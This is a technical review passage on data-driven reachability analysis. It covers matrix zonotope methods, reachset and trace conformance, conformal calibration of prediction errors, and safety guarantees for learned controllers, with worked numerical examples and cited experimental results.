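Alanwar and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated stirred-tank reactor, a standard nonlinear test case with two states. They left out the padding, and the computed sets still contained the reachable sets from the known model. They report that leaving it out worked in their examples when there was enough data, but acknowledge that the guarantee needs it.

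In 2023 Alanwar and colleagues compared three algorithms on the reactor again, with different initial states and much less noise. The sets from Algorithm 1 did not contain the model-based sets, because no linear model describes the reactor. This failure matters in practice because the rank check doesn't test whether a system is linear. The polynomial algorithm came closer to the reactor's behaviour, but its guarantee applies only if the reactor's equations are polynomial. Algorithm 6 gave the largest sets.

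They also tested Algorithm 6 on a small experimental car, using recordings from earlier drives. The inputs were steering angle and speed, and the output was position, measured by motion capture. The computed sets enclosed the car's path. However, they were single-step predictions, so errors could not accumulate, and one path tests only a few points of each set. The noise bound has two components, which suggests that the state was position alone. If so, the test did not meet the theory's requirement that the next state be a function of the recorded state and input, because a car's next position also depends on the direction it faces.

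### Extensions from 2022 to 2026

Some systems follow different linear rules in different regions. A robot's foot, for example, behaves differently once it touches the ground. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis for Piecewise Affine Systems*, Xie, Betz and colleagues (2025) sort the data by region and compute a separate set of models for each. At every time step, they cut the reachable set along the region boundaries, move each piece forward with its region's models and take the union. They store the result as a hybrid zonotope, in which some factors can only be −1 or 1, so one set can consist of several separate pieces.

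This method requires the engineer to know the regions and the noise bound, and the data from each region must pass the rank check. In a test with two regions, where the state rotates in opposite directions, the computed sets contained the model-based ones. Computing time grew exponentially with the number of steps because a set can split again at every boundary.

Another approach is to add variables to the description of a nonlinear system so that it becomes linear or nearly linear. Suppose x₁ becomes 0.9x₁ and x₂ becomes 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₁² at each step. Treating x₁² as a third variable makes all three equations linear, because x₁² is multiplied by 0.81 at each step. Naderi, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings*, use this idea for systems with unknown equations. They choose a list of functions that includes the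 original state, fit a linear model to them, and enclose the remaining prediction errors.

For most systems, no finite list of functions makes the equations exactly linear, and there is no general method for choosing a good one. Naderi and colleagues report much tighter sets than earlier methods in simulations and on a real vehicle, particularly for predictions many steps ahead. They measure the prediction errors only at the data points and use a covering radius to extend them to the whole region, so the result still depends on a bound on how fast the system can change between data points.

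*Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Reachability Analysis* (2022) applies the linear fit, residual box and covering radius to data with measurement noise. It uses a window of recent data, and it too needs values for the Lipschitz constant and the covering radius.

The online method of Naderi, Hegazy and Alanwar is for systems that change over time, for instance through wear. It updates the set of models with every new measurement and gives older data less weight. The engineer must supply an initial set that contains the true model, and a limit on how much the model can change per step. In a simulation with slowly drifting matrices, the online method's sets contained the true matrices, but Algorithm 1's did not.

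For the stirred tank, the online method produced smaller sets than Algorithm 6 with 35 recorded runs. Its linear model follows the reactor's recent behaviour because it gives newer measurements more weight, and the method forms the residual box from only the five latest data points. Five points cannot cover much of a space with two states and two inputs. A longer window would capture more of the nonlinearity but enlarge the box. Naderi and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold while the data are sparse.

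## What to do when the noise bound is unknown

Matrix zonotope methods need a noise bound, and engineers often have no good source for one. A data sheet may list a sensor's maximum error, but it does not cover gusts of wind or the effects that a simplified model leaves out. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, describe earlier work on robot arms in which often no model was consistent with the data under the assumed bound, so the engineers had to raise it by hand. Gaussian noise has no bound, because arbitrarily large values can occur.

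Althoff's group and Alanwar's group have each developed a way to estimate the size of the uncertainty from recorded data. Both methods give a probabilistic guarantee instead of the certainty that a correct noise bound provides.

### Making a model conformant

In *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, Lützow and Althoff (2025) call a model reachset-conformant if its reachable outputs contain all outputs of the real system at every time step and in every test case. A test case is an intended initial state and an intended sequence of inputs. The outputs are what the sensors record, which may be only part of the state. If all reachable outputs of a conformant model are safe, all outputs of the real system are safe too.

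Nobody can record every possible output, so the procedure asks only that the model's reachable outputs contain the recorded ones:

1. Take a nominal model, from physics or from a standard fit.
2. Decide where uncertainty enters, for example in the initial state, the inputs or the sensors, and give each source a zonotope of fixed shape and unknown size.
3. For each recorded run, subtract the nominal model's outputs from the measured outputs.
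4. Find the sizes that keep the reachable outputs as small as possible while they still contain every measurement.
5. Verify the resulting model with ordinary reachability analysis.

Step 4 is a linear program, which means minimising a linear cost under linear equations and inequalities:

minimise γα subject to d = Mβ, |β| ≤ Hα, α ≥ 0

Here α lists the unknown sizes, and d lists the deviations from step 3. The vector β contains disturbances that would explain those deviations, and M describes how these disturbances affect the outputs. H assigns each disturbance its size limit, and γ measures how much each size widens the reachable outputs.

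In a simple example, the nominal model is x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) + w(k) and the sensor reading is y(k) = x(k) + v(k), where w and v have unknown bounds α_w and α_v. A run starts at exactly 2, so the model without noise predicts 1.6 and then 1.28. The sensor reads 1.65 and 1.20, which differ from the predictions by +0.05 and −0.08. The reachable output extends α_w + α_v to either side of the prediction after one step and 1.8α_w + α_v after two, because 80% of the first disturbance remains. The program minimises the sum of these two widths, with the first at least 0.05 and the second at least 0.08. It returns α_w = 0.0375 and α_v = 0.0125. Attributing the deviations to sensor noise alone would require α_v = 0.08 and make the sets 23% wider in total.

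In the preprint of *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, Lützow and Althoff (2024) tested the procedure on four simulated systems. With the right equations, it found sets as small as those from the true uncertainties. The sets were 1.88 times as large when it allowed only additive sensor errors, and 1.02 times as large when it also had to estimate unknown parameters. For two nonlinear systems whose equations were unknown too, a search that evolves candidate formulas gave sets 6.5 times as large.

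They also identified a model of an automated car from 84 recorded runs of six time steps each, and checked it on 304 other runs of ten steps. The reachable sets contained 98.9% of the new measurements when the car's parameters were known, and 93.6% when the method estimated them. The 1.1% of measurements outside the sets in the first case could be spread over as many as 11% of the runs. Tripled uncertainty sets gave reachable sets that contained all the new measurements, but they needed those measurements to know that a factor of three was enough.

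### From recorded data to unseen behaviour

Alanwar and colleagues objected to conformance in 2023 because of such misses. In the earlier one-state example, the predictions of a nominal model with a = 0.8 differ from the three recorded values by at most 0.05, so adding a disturbance of 0.05 makes the model conformant with the data. For initial states between 1 and 2, it predicts values from 0.75 to 1.65, but the real system can reach any value from 0.7 to 1.7.

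Lützow and Althoff accept that a finite recording establishes conformance only for the measurements in it. They object to methods that start from a noise bound because such a bound is hard to specify for a real system.

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, answer the 2023 objection with a probability. Suppose the program has d unknown sizes and n recorded test cases. Add one new test case and solve the program for all n + 1. At most d of them determine the solution, and removing any other changes nothing. The new case can therefore violate the model fitted to the other n only if it is among those d. If all the test cases are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be among them. On average, the model therefore covers a new test case with probability at least

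1 − d/(n + 1)

The result holds for any distribution, including one with unbounded noise. In the one-state example, d is 1 and n is 3, so the bound is 75%. A 95% bound requires 19 data points.

Coverage can be good on average but poor for a particular recording, so Lützow and colleagues also bound the probability that this happens. For a pendulum model with five unknown sizes, 500 recorded runs guarantee at least 95% coverage with a confidence above 99.9999%. Raising the coverage to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs.

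They tested the bounds on a simulated pendulum, a simulated quadrotor and recordings from an industrial robot, using 200 runs each time and repeating the identification 50 times. The bounds on average coverage were about 98%, 92% and 97%. Models that had to reproduce whole output sequences covered 98%, 97% and 98% of new runs.

For the quadrotor, coverage was at least 90% in all 50 repetitions. Two alternatives that set some runs aside for calibration fell below 90% in up to 12 and up to 16 repetitions. But each had only 12 calibration runs, a number chosen to match the guaranteed average, so the comparison doesn't show how they would do with more.

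The guarantee requires the recorded runs to come from the same distribution as future operation. Lützow and colleagues state that it does not hold under changed operating conditions. If the sensors are noisy, it covers only their readings, not the true states.

### Trace and simulation conformance

Reachset conformance treats each time step separately, so it can transfer properties that concern one moment at a time, such as "the car is never past 40 metres". It cannot generally transfer properties about the order of events within a run, such as "once the car has slowed below 5 metres per second, it does not speed up again", because a sequence of reachable sets doesn't record which values belong to the same run.

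Trace conformance requires the model to reproduce each output sequence of the real system as a whole. The model with α_w = 0.0375 and α_v = 0.0125 does not. It can produce a first deviation of +0.05 only if both disturbances are at their upper limits, and the second deviation then cannot be lower than −0.02. The recorded second deviation of −0.08 lies inside the reachable set, but the model cannot produce both readings in one run. Requiring it to do so gives α_w = 0.011 and α_v = 0.061 and makes the sets 16% wider in total. Properties about the order of outputs that hold for this model also hold for the real system.

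Simulation conformance also requires the model to reproduce the sequence of states, so properties of the model carry over to the real system even when they concern quantities that are not outputs. It requires recordings of the full state. Liu and colleagues argue that simulation conformance can be too restrictive for a system with many states when only a few outputs matter for safety. With reachset conformance, the engineer can use a much simpler internal model.

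In 2025, Lützow and Althoff wrote that trace conformance mostly works only approximately or makes models overly conservative. The 2026 experiments were more favourable to it. On the quadrotor, the trace-conformant sets were only 1% larger than the reachset-conformant ones, and the program took about 1 second instead of 6.7. Simulation conformance made the quadrotor's sets 67% larger. The reachset-conformant models of the pendulum and the quadrotor reproduced none of the unseen runs as whole sequences.

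### Combining models of components

Large machines consist of parts from different suppliers, and testing every combination is expensive. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) prove that connecting conformant models of the parts in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop gives a conformant model of the whole. The probability bound also extends to the combined model, where d is the total number of sizes identified for all parts.

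The connection must pass on the first model's reachable sets, not just its individual runs. Suppose a real component outputs 1 and then −1, while its model outputs either 1 twice or −1 twice. The model is reachset-conformant because each real value is reachable at its time step. If the next component subtracts the earlier value from the later one, the real result is −2, but every run of the first model gives 0. The combined model covers −2 only if the second component receives every sequence one can pick from the first model's reachable sets.

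In experiments with a car brake on a test bench, a model identified from six braking tests also contained the measurements from two others, recorded at different temperatures. This is weak evidence because all the tests used the same pressure command. With six unknown sizes and six tests, the formula guarantees at most 14% coverage. The authors say useful guarantees would need considerably more tests.

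In another experiment, they treated the hydraulic unit as a black box, trained a small neural network to predict its pressure, and added uncertainty inside the network and at its output until the reachable sets contained all the recorded pressures. A learned model can therefore serve as the nominal model, although its reachable sets were wider than the physics-based model's.

### Calibrating prediction errors

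Alanwar's group starts from a fitted model as well, but measures its errors on runs that played no part in the fit. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, adapt conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses past errors to put a margin around new predictions. For a linear system, the procedure is:

1. Divide the recorded runs into a training set and a calibration set.
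2. Fit A and B to the training runs by least squares.
3. For every run, start the fitted model at the recorded initial state and apply the recorded inputs, without correcting the prediction along the way. The recorded state minus the prediction is the error e(k).
4. Divide each component of e(k) by its standard deviation over the training runs. The largest absolute value over all components and time steps is the run's score.
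5. Choose a threshold q from the sorted scores of the calibration runs.
6. Move the initial set and the input sets forward through the fitted model. At each step, add a box whose half-width in each component is q times the standard deviation from step 4.

If a new run scores at most q, it stays inside the computed sets at every step. The calibration runs are a random sample, so the guarantee has both a confidence level and a probability. With 95% confidence in the calibration, a new run stays inside the sets with a probability of at least 95%. The user can choose other values for both.

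When both levels are 95%, 59 calibration runs are enough if q is the largest of their scores. This threshold is too low only if none of the 59 scores is in the highest 5% of the score distribution, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With 58 runs, the probability would be 5.1%. The number of runs needed does not depend on how many time steps a run has, because each run contributes a single score. With 100 runs, q can be the second-largest score.

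By the same calculation, a conformant model with one unknown size also needs 59 test cases for this guarantee, and one with five sizes needs 181. Huang and colleagues use only one adjustable number, q, but they need separate runs for training.

Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees 95% coverage only on average over possible calibration sets. In 1,000 repetitions with 100 calibration runs each, its threshold was too low 44% of the time. The stricter threshold was too low 3.7% of the time, consistent with the theory.

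Huang and colleagues also compared their calibrated sets with matrix zonotope sets on the five-dimensional benchmark, and gave the matrix zonotope method the true noise bound. The matrix zonotope sets had 2.6 times the volume of the calibrated sets when the noise shifted all components together, and 47 million times the volume, or about 34 times the width in each direction, when it acted on each component independently. They are larger partly because they contain every state that noise within the bound can produce, while the calibrated sets may miss 5% of runs.

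For nonlinear systems, Huang and colleagues fit a separate linear model with a constant term at each time step, so they don't need a Lipschitz constant. In a two-dimensional test, the reachable sets contained 99.96% of runs on average. To handle measurement noise, the method still requires a level that the sensor error rarely exceeds, which is not available from the data.

### Learned controllers

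The matrix zonotope guarantee can apply to a robot steered by a neural network, even if the network is too complicated to analyse. The computation pairs every reachable state with every allowed input, so it covers any controller whose inputs stay in the allowed set. A hard limit on the motor command is enough to keep them there. The guarantee still requires the system to be of the assumed type and the noise bound to be correct.

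Probabilistic guarantees are more fragile, because a new controller produces inputs and states that may have been rare in the recordings. In the brake study, for example, engineers doubled a gain in the pressure controller. The pressure then rose faster, and the old model's sets did not cover part of the next test. Lützow and colleagues restored conformance by enlarging the uncertainty sets to fit the new recording, but a single run is not enough data to restore a useful probability bound.

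Controllers trained for performance often push inputs to their limits, which drives the state towards the edge of the reachable set. Huang and colleagues tested this case on the five-dimensional system. They calibrated with random initial states and random inputs, then changed the initial states, the controller or both. For comparison, they calibrated two other kinds of sets directly on the recorded states, one using the fitted model and one without it. The table gives the percentage of new runs that stayed inside the sets at every step:

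| Test conditions | Prediction errors | States, with model | States, without model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 100.00 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Initial states at the corners of the set | 99.98 | 62.1 | 73.8 |
| Feedback controller | 100.00 | 97.0 | 83.0 |
| Corner starts and extreme constant inputs | 100.00 | 66.7 | 11.3 |

The sets based on prediction errors kept their coverage under new controllers because part of the error comes from the process noise, which doesn't depend on the controller. The rest comes from mistakes in the fitted A and B and changes with the states and inputs. If this second part adds at most ρ to any score, raising the threshold from q to q + 2ρ extends the guarantee to every controller with allowed inputs. But ρ depends on the true model, and Huang and colleagues leave estimating it from data to future work. The sets' coverage under new controllers is therefore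 an experimental result for one linear system, and the nonlinear test had no controller. The sets also had about six times the volume of those calibrated on states, which helped them keep their coverage when the controller changed.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, makes the problem harder because the controller keeps changing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) adds a safety layer that computes the reachable set of each planned motion from data and corrects the action if the set touches an obstacle. The method outperformed other safe learning methods of the time in simulation, but it uses matrix zonotopes, which require a noise bound and a Lipschitz constant. Using calibrated prediction errors instead removes both requirements, but the guarantee then depends on the distribution of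 the calibration runs.

Recalibrating after every change of controller would restore the guarantee, but it would take at least 59 new runs each time for the levels above, all made before the new controller had been verified. With 95% confidence per calibration, about one in 20 could still give too low a threshold. This is manageable for a controller that engineers update twice a year, but not for one that changes after every few trials. During training, a cautious noise bound and a hard limit on the inputs are more practical, if the resulting sets are small enough to be useful. After training, engineers can record runs with the finished controller and calibrate on those. Conformance is the better choice if they have a physical model and can measure only some of the states, and calibrated prediction errors are better if they can measure all the states but have no model.
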